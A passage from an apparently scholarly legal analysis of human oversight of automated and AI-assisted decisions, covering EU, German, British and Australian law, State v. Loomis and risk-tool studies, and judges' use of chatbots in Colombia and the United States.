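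The test also makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on how its customers use the score. The same score is a decision if the bank receiving it refuses nearly everyone with a low score, and advice if the bank treats it as a minor factor. SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses it. It can ask its customers to promise in their contracts not to rely too heavily on the score, but such a promise is weak evidence of what loan officers do.

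### German, British and EU limits

Legislators have drawn the line between human and automated decisions in different places. In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits this and the authority has no discretion and no margin of assessment (room for evaluative judgement). An authority that uses automation must also consider relevant facts a person supplies that the automated process would miss. The separate tax and social security codes are looser and permit full automation unless something about the case calls for an official.

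Section 35a is easy to apply because lawyers can classify a power before anyone builds the software. Its weak point is the word "entirely", because an authority can add an official who clicks "confirm" and then say that the act is no longer fully automated. The section does not set a test for what the official must do.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The rules in force since February 2026 replace the general prohibition with permission subject to safeguards, although stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. British courts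 don't have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, because the EU Court gave it after Britain left the EU, and the new wording focuses on the person who takes the final decision, not on a company that supplied a score.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many systems for credit scoring and for deciding who gets public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since July 2026 had postponed the Act's high-risk duties. For credit scoring and benefits, they now start on 2 December 2027.

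The AI Act also does not determine whether an output is a decision. A bank could comply with every oversight duty, and a credit score could still count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR because the bank's well-trained staff almost always refuse people with low scores.

### Three hundred cases a day

Suppose a city "may" give hardship grants to residents. A model scores each application from 0 to 100 and drafts a letter. One officer approves 300 drafts in a 7.5-hour day, which leaves 90 seconds for each. She reads the score and a one-line reason, and rarely opens the application. Today the model recommended 200 grants and 100 refusals, and she approved them all.

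In Australia, the city would argue that the officer reached a conclusion in every case. Celantano hadn't known that his letter dealt with interest, but this officer knows that she is refusing a grant. That probably meets the test as the majority summarised it, which requires a conclusion but not a good one. But the majority also relied on the trial judge's findings, which described a decision-maker who considers the application and the reasons given for it. An officer who sees only a score hasn't done that. If she selects all 300 drafts and approves them with one click, it is hard to say that she reached any conclusion about application 174. Kerr would treat all 300 letters as decisions and leave refused applicants to argue that the decisions were unlawful.

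In the EU, a court would look at the 100 low scores. If the officer refuses nearly all of them every day, the score looks like the real decision. The city would point out that the SCHUFA ruling concerned a private agency and contracts, whereas the city runs the model itself, so applicants know whom to ask for an explanation. That distinction is reasonable but may not help the city much, because European data protection authorities already require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. If the officer's approval is only a token, the city needs safeguards for the applicants and a law that authorises automated grants.

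In Germany, the city would depend on the officer's click to avoid section 35a, because it has discretion over the grants. In Britain, it would have to show that 90 seconds and a one-line reason count as meaningful involvement, which would be easier if the officer had opened some of the files and sometimes disagreed. The AI Act sets no maximum caseload, but once its duties apply, the city would struggle to explain how an officer with 300 cases a day could stay alert to automation bias.

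The city could redesign the work so that the software sends the 200 grants automatically and the officer spends the day on the 100 possible refusals, with four and a half minutes for each. This would improve the city's position in the EU and Britain, because the officer would properly consider the cases of the people with most to lose. In Germany the automatic grants would breach section 35a, though the recipients would be unlikely to complain. In Australia the 200 successful applicants would have letters, but no official would have reached a conclusion about their applications. Unless a statute adopted the computer's output as the decision, the city could argue, as the tax office did, that it had never decided to pay them.

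## Risk scores in sentencing: State v. Loomis

The EU Court's test for a credit score depends on how lenders usually act on it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), which concerned how far a judge may use a risk score in sentencing, the Wisconsin Supreme Court looked only at how one judge had explained one sentence. The court assumed that a judge who sees a score and gives other reasons for the sentence still makes the decision. Researchers have tested this assumption by comparing decisions that judges made with and without scores.

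### The score in Loomis's file

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement let the judge consider the dropped charges, and the judge did not believe Loomis's account.

Before sentencing, the judge received a background report that included a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that predicts reoffending from a person's criminal file and an interview. The opinion, in FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, describes a bar chart that rated Loomis, on scales of one to ten, as a high risk for misconduct before trial, reoffending and violent reoffending.

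Wisconsin's corrections department had adopted COMPAS to help its staff plan supervision and treatment. The report warned that the scores were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence", but the prosecutor cited them as a sentencing factor. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, then ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

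### Secrecy, group data and gender

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that using COMPAS had violated due process, which gives defendants a right to a sentence based on accurate information. He could not check the accuracy of his scores because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret. The court answered that he had seen the same scores as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers about his record, which included 12 arrests. Checking them would have let him correct a wrong number of arrests, but not show that COMPAS gave arrests too much weight.

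The court knew that the evidence on accuracy was mixed. A New York study had found COMPAS satisfactory. A 2007 California study found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, but a 2010 California study found it reliable. Nobody had tested it on people in Wisconsin. An analysis of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, had found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk far more often than white ones, though Northpointe disputed this.

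Loomis also argued that using COMPAS violated his right to an individualized sentence, because it predicts how groups of similar people behave. Someone who is young, unemployed and first arrested early in life can score high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score were the determinative factor, but it thought that the score, as one factor among several, gave the judge more information about the individual. The corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with the scores in about 10 percent of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion.

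Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS took his gender into account. The court held that this made the predictions more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women, and that he had not proved the judge relied on gender. He did not bring an equal protection claim, under which even an accurate generalisation about men can be unconstitutional.

### Consider, but do not rely

The court let judges use COMPAS to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and to set the conditions of that supervision. Judges may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. They must also explain the factors besides COMPAS that independently support the sentence.

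Any presentence report containing a COMPAS score must now include a written warning to the judge that the method is secret and the scores describe groups. It must also include warnings that the scores may show racial disparity, that no study has validated them for Wisconsin's population, and that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing.

These rules are hard to follow together. A judge may use the score to help decide whether Loomis would be safe on probation but not whether he should go to prison, and for a defendant like him, answering one question answers the other. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, a republished ProPublica article, suggested that judges might find the instructions hard to follow in practice.

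Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack worried that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. In her view, a judge may consider a score but not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to evaluate the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also admitted that the justices did not understand COMPAS. They had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers, and they had refused a brief from Northpointe. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

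### Proving that a score was determinative

The Wisconsin court did not define "determinative". The natural meaning is that the sentence would have been different without the score. The court concluded that the score had not changed Loomis's sentence, because the judge had given other reasons for it at sentencing and said at a later hearing that it "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS.

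Judges can nearly always give reasons for a sentence besides the risk score. They can call the crime serious, and most defendants with a high score have a criminal record to cite. These reasons also overlap with the score, since COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history. A judge who cites a defendant's record and then says that COMPAS confirms the risk has partly counted the same arrests twice. This makes it doubtful that a defendant's history can support a sentence "independently" of the score.

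The judge's later statement is also weak evidence because even an honest judge may not know how much a number mattered. In a review of research on judges and risk tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, list several experiments in which judges showed anchoring, the tendency of a number seen earlier to pull a later judgement towards it. A judge who has seen three high bars can't sentence the same person again without having seen them. The Wisconsin court accepted the sentencing judge's own guess about what he would have done without the scores, whereas in *Hippolyte* the English Court of Appeal was reluctant to guess what an authority would have done if it had used its discretion properly.

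Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS, and argued that judges should never consider it. The justices therefore did not have to examine closely how much the score had contributed to the sentence.

A defendant has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor. The best evidence would be a transcript in which the judge calls the case close and says that the score decided it, but judges who have read *Loomis*, decided in 2016, know to avoid saying that. Requiring judges to state other reasons may still do some good, because a judge may notice that those reasons are weak. But courts applying the rule mostly review the judge's explanation, just as American courts review an agency's written reasons without asking what the official read.

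### Kentucky and Virginia

The first large studies suggested that the problem was judges disregarding risk scores. A rule that trusts judges' explanations would be dangerous if judges simply followed the scores. Most of the tools studied were simple formulas that add up points for things like age and past convictions.

Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. The American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017) summarises law professor Megan Stevenson's study of more than one million Kentucky criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of people released before trial rose only a little, and missed court dates and pretrial crime rose too. Stevenson found that the tool had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for regional trends. Using the same research, The Intercept (2020) reported that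 releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. More than half of that increase had disappeared by early 2016, as judges returned to their earlier habits.

The form of the advice seems to matter as well as the prediction. Albright studied Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when judges received the same predictions as before but with different recommendations. The new recommendations affected what judges did. Loomis's judge saw a COMPAS chart, and the prosecutor supplied the recommendation.

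Virginia introduced a tool in 2003 that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that Virginia judges often departed from the tool's advice, and that its influence declined over time. A defendant's age, marital status, employment and race helped predict the departures. These departures led to longer sentences for Black defendants, while the other characteristics were associated with leniency. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated judges always following the tool, and found that sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending. This result is tentative, because the simulation assumes that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same scores.

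*Roadblock to Reform*, an American Constitution Society report on both states, describes tremendous variation, hidden by statewide averages, in how closely judges followed the recommendations. A defendant may come before a judge who ignores the score or one who follows it closely, and the *Loomis* test treats both judges alike if they give similar reasons.

### Trials in Dane County and Utah

A before-and-after study can't fully separate the effect of a tool from other changes in the courts. Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, therefore ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores arrested people on their risk of missing court or committing new crimes. The scores are based on age and eight factors about criminal history, and a local formula turns them into a bail recommendation. Clerks gave the PSA to the court commissioner, who sets bail, only when the case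 number was even (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the first analysis covered 1,891 cases.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the commissioners' decisions with the tool's recommendations in both groups. When commissioners couldn't see the recommendation, they made the same choice in 70 percent of cases. When they could see it, they agreed in about 75.5 percent. Nearly all of the agreement would have happened without the PSA, so the second figure alone doesn't show that the commissioners relied heavily on it. This supports the Supreme Court's refusal in *Consumers' Research* to infer rubber-stamping from a high rate of approval.

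*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which show a larger effect on some people. Among those with the second-highest score for new crime, commissioners released 45 percent without requiring money when they could see the PSA, and 58 percent when they couldn't. But the PSA made no measurable difference to new crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Griffin and colleagues think that the PSA probably classified risk poorly in Dane County and that bail deterred only about 5 percent of people.

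The commissioners may have been right to resist. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA automatically would have produced worse classifications than the commissioners' own decisions, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have reoffended. A language model of the time also did worse than the commissioners, though that is weak evidence about today's models.

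*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from a newer trial in Utah, where judges made the first bail decision from the file alone, with no hearing and no lawyers. Of the people the PSA recommended releasing, judges released about 20 percent when they couldn't see its advice and about 28 percent when they could. Seeing the advice raised overall agreement with the PSA from about 42 to 48 percent. It also raised agreement by about six percentage points in Dane County, although the commissioners there were more lenient than the PSA and the Utah judges were much harsher.

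Both trials measure an average over a particular group of judges. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reassigned some of the Dane County cases to simulated judges to test how judges' biases can change the measured effect. A commissioner who sees the PSA in half of the cases may also apply what they learn from it to the other half, which would make the tool look less influential than it is.

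### Automation bias among officials

Judges may resist a tool because they are independent and confident in their own judgement, whereas civil servants have managers and targets. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group made up of civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the experiments did not find automation bias.

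In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whatever its source. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a national scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused many families of childcare benefit fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, reviewers may become less careful as the scandal fades.

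These experiments compared two kinds of adviser, so a person who accepts advice from both too readily shows no automation bias by their measure. This is an important gap because the legal test for abdication is whether the official used judgement at all, and someone who defers to every adviser would also fail it.

The DOGE staff who sorted the humanities grants apparently rejected none of ChatGPT's reasons for cancelling them, but they had wanted to cancel grants anyway. When someone accepts every answer, a log of acceptances would look the same whether they were deferring to the machine or using it to justify a choice they had already made.

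### Judges with a language model

Nearly all the evidence on judges concerns tools that produce a number or a one-line recommendation. A language model can write a fluent argument about the particular defendant, which judges may find harder to dismiss than a bar chart of risk scores.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment so far, with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. The researchers built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that can search about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. They randomly assigned 1,197 judges to get the chatbot and training in using it for judicial work, 180 to get the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and 182 to get only the general course.

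Judges who received the specific training sent about 212 more prompts each than the group without the chatbot, while those who took the general course sent only about 25 more. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that a district with a typical share of trained judges resolved 6.3 percent more cases in a year. Appeals per resolved case did not rise, and in blind comparisons the judges' later opinions rated at least as well as their earlier ones.

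These results are encouraging about speed, but they are less informative about who made the decisions. The appeal records cover only the first months, and it will take years to learn how many of the decisions higher courts reverse. A language model graded the quality of the opinions, and it agreed with two Pakistani lawyers about 71 percent of the time, close to the rate at which the lawyers agreed with each other. The trial included no deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show how often judges would have caught a mistake.

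Nearly 60 percent of the prompts in the chat logs asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal rule. About a fifth asked the chatbot to write or edit something the judge had already decided. Another fifth handed over substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little input from the judge. Some of those judges may have reworked the answer thoroughly. Even so, the logs show a kind of reliance that rates of agreement can't, because they record whether a judge asked for help expressing a decision or reaching one.

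### Green's argument against human oversight

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that existing research gives no sign that judges over-rely on these tools, and think this should calm fears about automation bias in court. That is a fair reading of the bail and sentencing studies, but it is less reassuring about whether the judges improved the decisions. A judge who overrides a good recommendation because of a defendant's race acts unlawfully and makes the outcome worse, even though the judge is not relying too much on the tool.

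Some judges do improve on the algorithm when they depart from it, according to a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. Those judges were less likely to release people facing aggravated or violent charges. The judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address did little to predict misconduct. Both groups exercised independent judgement, so a court that looked only for independence could not tell them apart.

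In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He concluded that the policies do harm, because they make flawed tools seem acceptable and shift blame from agencies and vendors to the person overseeing the tool. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve the system.

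*Loomis* fits his argument well. Nobody had tested COMPAS in Wisconsin, its maker kept the method secret, and the justices did not understand it. They let judges use its scores because a judge would read warnings about them and make the final decision, but they cited no evidence that such warnings change how judges use a score.

The public may be easily reassured too. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people in two experiments to rate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants rated decisions by a machine alone as less fair than decisions by a human judge. Overall, this difference disappeared when a human reviewed the machine's recommendation, even minimally. It disappeared completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing",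 in which nominal oversight lends legitimacy to a flawed process.

One reply to Green is that human reviewers are less passive than he suggests, as the judges in Kentucky, Virginia and Utah showed. This answers the claim that people always defer, but it does little to show that they catch the right errors. A better reply is that judges are not there only to catch errors. Loomis could explain himself to the judge, and an appeal court could demand reasons. A judge who corrects no errors can still hear the defendant and give reasons, though the hearing is worth less if the judge treats the score as beyond argument.

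Defenders of risk tools can also point to how judges perform alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges released people with a 75 percent predicted risk of misconduct nearly as often as people with a 48 percent risk. In a simulation, an algorithm could have cut crime by up to about a quarter. If Green's requirements delayed a good tool for years, the delay would harm defendants and victims. His proposal still seems right for tools like COMPAS in 2016, whose accuracy a state could have tested before giving its judges the scores. Brandon Garrett and John Monahan similarly argue in *Judging Risk* that lawmakers and judges need to regulate how judges use risk information, not only the tools.

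### From averages to one defendant

Even with a perfect study, someone in Loomis's position would still have a problem of proof. Suppose a lawyer collects the sentences one judge gave to 200 people with similar crimes and records. Of these people, 100 scored seven and 100 scored eight, and the chart labels eight and above as "high". The judge imprisoned 40 of those who scored seven and 60 of those who scored eight. The two groups are otherwise alike, so the label probably sent about 20 more people to prison.

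That is strong evidence about the judge. But of the 60 people with an eight who went to prison, about 40 would have gone anyway. If the label never kept anyone out of prison, the chance that it sent any one of them there is 20 in 60, or one in three. A defendant who must provide clear and convincing evidence would lose, even though the judge was plainly using the score in a way that *Loomis* forbids. If the effect were six percentage points, as in the bail trials, the chance would be even lower.

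If the judge wrote down a provisional sentence before opening the COMPAS chart, the record would show whether the score had changed anything. That would be better evidence than the judge's guess about what the sentence would have been without COMPAS. A laboratory experiment described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi measured influence in a similar way, and participants changed their predictions in 7 percent of cases after receiving algorithmic advice. Recording a provisional sentence would take more of the judge's time, and some judges might stick to their first figure and ignore a useful warning.

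## Judges and arbitrators who use chatbots

The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis saw a risk score and then gave his own reasons for the sentence. A chatbot can also write the reasons, which are the main evidence that a judge has decided a case. Courts in Colombia, the United States and Canada have dealt with rulings written with the help of an AI model. American courts had already decided how much of their work judges may delegate to other people.

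### Masters, magistrate judges and clerks

Walter La Buy, a federal trial judge in Chicago, had two complicated antitrust suits from the shoe repair trade and a full calendar. He sent both to a special master, usually a private lawyer whom a court appoints for a particular task, to hear the evidence and report findings. In *La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957), the US Supreme Court upheld an order that he take the cases back, calling the arrangement "little less than an abdication of the judicial function". The Court thought the difficulty of the cases was a reason for an experienced judge to try them. But La Buy could let a master calculate each plaintiff's damages once he had decided whether anyone was liable.

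Congress has allowed more delegation to magistrate judges, whom the trial judges of each federal district appoint for fixed terms. Magistrate judges decide most preliminary questions themselves. On a motion that could end a case, they usually write a recommendation, and the district judge must decide afresh any part that a party objects to. In *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), the Supreme Court let a district judge accept a magistrate's view of which witnesses to believe without hearing the witnesses in person. In 1985 it held that district judges need not review parts that nobody objects to. If both sides consent, a magistrate judge can decide a whole civil case.

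A federal judge may lawfully sign some recommendations without examining them. Congress has authorised this, the recommendation comes from a judicial officer, and both sides can read it and object. A chatbot's draft usually has none of these safeguards. A court could send the draft to both sides and have the judge decide every objection. That would be fairer than using the draft secretly, but Congress has not provided for it.

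Law clerks, usually recent law graduates, research cases and often write first drafts of opinions. The judge can question a clerk about a draft and knows that the clerk has read the file. Under the Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines on AI, judges may not delegate the power to decide cases to clerks or software, however capable they are.

Judges also use drafts written by the parties' lawyers. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a trial judge announced that a woman had won her job discrimination case, asked her lawyer to draft findings, and let the city respond before issuing his own version. The Supreme Court criticised judges who copy the winner's draft word for word, but held that even copied findings "are those of the court", so an appeal court can overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. Judge McMahon used a similar rule when she treated ChatGPT's answers about the humanities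 grants as the government's own.

The Supreme Court was less forgiving in *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010). A Georgia judge had privately asked the state's lawyers to draft an order against a death-row prisoner and signed it. The order described statements by someone who had never testified in the case. The Court said it had never approved findings with "internal evidence suggesting that the judge may not have read them", and sent the case back.

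An invented precedent in an order also suggests that the judge did not check the reasoning. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals set aside a trial judge's order in a divorce case because it relied on two cases that don't exist. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order, and the appeal judges suspected that the lawyer had used AI. The trial judge had made the mistake the Supreme Court warned about in *Anderson*, adopting one side's draft uncritically, but the fake cases made it easier to detect.

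### Four questions in Cartagena

In January 2023 a Colombian judge openly used ChatGPT. The mother of an autistic boy had brought a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights, to make his health insurer stop charging fees for his therapy and pay for his transport. She won, and the insurer appealed to a labour judge in Cartagena, whom La Página's *Resuelven en Colombia el primer caso jurídico* identifies as Juan Manuel Padilla.

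Padilla upheld the ruling because the insurer had not shown that the family could pay. He then said he would use AI to extend the arguments for his decision, put four questions to ChatGPT 3.5 and copied the answers into his judgment. He asked whether an autistic child is exempt from the fees, whether judges should grant a *tutela* in such cases, whether the fees are a barrier to health care, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases. ChatGPT broadly answered yes to all four, but added that the result would depend on the facts.

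Two justices of Colombia's Constitutional Court and the national ombudsman asked for a review of the case because the country had no rules on judges' use of AI. In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, the court considered whether a judge or an AI had issued the ruling, since everyone has a right to a decision from the judge whom the law designates. It also considered whether the ruling had proper reasons or rested on ChatGPT's errors and biases.

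Padilla's ruling survived because he had reached his decision before consulting ChatGPT. In his judgment, he identified the position he would take, the constitutional rules and a precedent with the same facts. He concluded that the fees were a barrier to the boy's health care, and only then turned to ChatGPT. He also testified that he had decided first. The court therefore concluded that ChatGPT had not taken over his judicial function.

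The order of a judgment is weak evidence of the order in which the judge reasoned, because a judge could ask ChatGPT first and put its answers last. Padilla's second question, whether judges should grant these claims, is one someone would ask before deciding. But the lower court had already ruled for the boy and a precedent supported the same result, so Padilla plausibly didn't need ChatGPT to reach his conclusion. His own reasons would also have been enough to support the ruling without ChatGPT's four answers.

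The Corte Constitucional could take testimony from Padilla about how he had reached his decision. An American appeal court would be very unlikely to do that, because American courts based the bar on probing officials' reasoning on a comparison with judges, who could not be questioned about theirs.

### What the Constitutional Court required

The court tested ChatGPT in March 2024 by repeating Padilla's questions. When it asked whether an autistic child was exempt from the fees, ChatGPT no longer gave a firm yes and replied that this varied by country. When the court framed the question as coming from a Colombian judge, ChatGPT mentioned the type of disability and the family's finances. In 2023 ChatGPT had cited a 2015 law as the source of the exemption, whereas the court relied on two other laws and a decree.

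The court also asked ChatGPT whether it could issue a judicial decision. ChatGPT answered that it lacked the capacity for legal judgement, and the court took this as evidence that the tool knows its own limits. That is poor evidence, since a model may describe itself as unreliably as it describes Colombian health law. The changing answers are much better evidence that a judge has to check its output.

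The court set out twelve principles for how judges and court staff use AI, without banning it. They include transparency, responsibility, privacy, verification, human control and the "non-substitution of human rationality". The court found that Padilla had respected the boy's privacy by typing no personal data into ChatGPT, but had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility. It ordered the judiciary's governing council to publish guidelines within four months and to send the judgment to every court in the country. The council, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), also published a plain-language guide to the judgment.

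The Corte Constitucional gave the boy more than Padilla had, extending the free transport from therapy sessions to all the travel his treatment required. It also ordered the insurer to make sure clinics knew about the exemption, because the insurer had granted it without telling them.

### Two withdrawn orders in the United States

In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI-made errors. One of them, Julien Neals in New Jersey, had refused on 30 June to dismiss a suit by investors in CorMedix, a drug company. According to Grassley (2025), a letter from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, the company's lawyers then wrote to complain that Neals's opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they had not made, quoted words that were not in the cited decisions, and got the results of some cases wrong.

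Henry Wingate's order of 20 July paused enforcement of a Mississippi law that bans diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools, according to News From The States. Wingate replaced the order three days later, after the state asked for corrections. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists the errors in the two rulings, among them misquoted state law and references to people who had no part in the case.

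Senator Chuck Grassley asked both judges for an explanation in October. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. Neals had banned this only by word of mouth, and he now has a written policy. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public documents from the case. Wingate now has a second clerk check every draft, and staff attach a printed copy of each case they cite.

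Both judges blamed a failure of human oversight, since in each case someone had published an early draft before the usual reviews. Neither explained who had published it or whether the judge had read it first. If the judge hadn't, a federal court had paused a state's law, or refused to end a lawsuit, through a document that its judge had not approved, which was a bigger problem than the use of AI. Joseph Pintarich's unread tax letter did not count as a decision about his interest, but Mississippi officials could hardly have ignored Wingate's order on that basis. People must generally obey a court's order until a court changes it.

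The two cases also involved a double delegation, because the judges relied on their staff for research and drafting, as judges usually do, and a staff member passed part of the work to a chatbot. Neals's intern used ChatGPT without telling him. A clerk's job depends on the judge's trust in the clerk's care and ability, and Joseph Story gave the same reason in 1839 for forbidding agents to appoint substitutes.

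Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use in Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals again declined to dismiss the suit in his corrected opinion in August. The new opinion is better evidence than the first that a judge considered the arguments. But the company's lawyers had to return to a judge who had already issued a ruling against them, whereas Raymond Lucia got a different judge after his improper hearing. The comparison isn't exact, because Neals was properly appointed and judges often correct their own rulings.

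### Guidance without a rule

On 31 July 2025 a federal judiciary task force sent interim guidance on AI to all federal judges and their staff. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), which set up the task force, described the guidance in a letter to Senator Grassley. The guidance cautions against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI, including deciding cases. It advises users to check everything an AI tool produces, take extreme care with new legal questions, and consider whether to disclose their use of AI.

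These are recommendations, and the task force left much of the detail to individual courts. Colombia's court made transparency a principle for all judges, whereas an American judge who follows the guidance can consider disclosure and decide against it. Grassley has called for permanent rules (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*). In June 2026, a federal judge in Texas told Law360 that each of the 94 federal districts was responsible for its own policy (*As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*).

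Judges' chambers differ in how they handle AI. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a random sample of 502 federal judges and received 112 answers, a response rate of 22 percent. About one in three respondents permitted AI use in their chambers, and one in four had no official policy. Judges with strong views about AI were perhaps more likely to reply, so the survey may overstate or understate how common its use is.

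The guidance doesn't define a core judicial function beyond the Administrative Office's examples. As far as the judges' letters show, neither Neals's intern nor Wingate's clerk asked a chatbot who should win. They used chatbots for research and for summarising documents, which the guidance permits if somebody checks the results. These tasks seem safe to delegate, but the resulting errors still ended up in the reasons for a ruling.

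### Independent judgment after Loper Bright

Many judges will want to use AI to interpret words. Under *Chevron* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute it administered if that reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to use "independent judgment" about whether an agency has stayed within its powers.

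Independence here means that someone else's reading can't bind the judge. Roberts accepted that judges may learn from an agency's interpretation, especially if it was issued around the time of the statute and has stayed consistent. Judges also use dictionaries, lawyers' arguments and clerks' memos, so using a model as one more source seems compatible with *Loper Bright*. But a judge who adopted the model's reading because it was reasonable, without deciding whether it was the best one, would be deferring to it much as judges deferred to agencies under *Chevron*.

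Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge in Alabama, has proposed a limited use of chatbots. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a landscaper who had installed an in-ground trampoline wanted his insurer to cover a lawsuit over an injury, and the parties disagreed about whether the installation was "landscaping". The court decided the case on another ground. Newsom agreed with the result but wrote separately that he had found the dictionaries unhelpful and had asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. He also asked whether installing the trampoline was landscaping, and the answer was yes.

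He argued that models learn from huge amounts of ordinary writing, which is the kind of evidence judges want when they look for ordinary meaning. He added that models are cheap to consult and sensitive to context. He acknowledged that they invent things, that they miss speech that never appears online, and that lawyers could try different prompts until they got the answer they wanted. He did not want judges to apply a model's definition mechanically.

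Newsom consulted chatbots again later that year in *United States v. Deleon*. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching the cashier, and the court had to decide whether he had "physically restrained" the victim, which would mean a longer sentence under the federal guidelines. Newsom asked three models what the phrase meant, ten times each. The 30 answers varied in wording, but most described restraint by bodily contact or a device. The answers again did not affect the result, because an earlier decision bound the court to uphold the longer sentence.

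Asking a model the same question ten times shows how stable its answer is, but the ten answers are closer to one person answering ten times than to ten people. The three models also learned from much of the same text. Agreement among all 30 answers is therefore useful evidence of common usage, but much weaker evidence than agreement among 30 randomly chosen speakers.

Newsom asked what "landscaping" usually means, which is like looking the word up in a dictionary. He also asked whether this trampoline counts as landscaping, which is nearly the same as asking who should win the case. A judge who has seen the answer to the second question may be drawn towards it, as judges in sentencing experiments are drawn towards a number they have seen. It would be safer for the judge to write down a tentative reading first and then ask only about the word.

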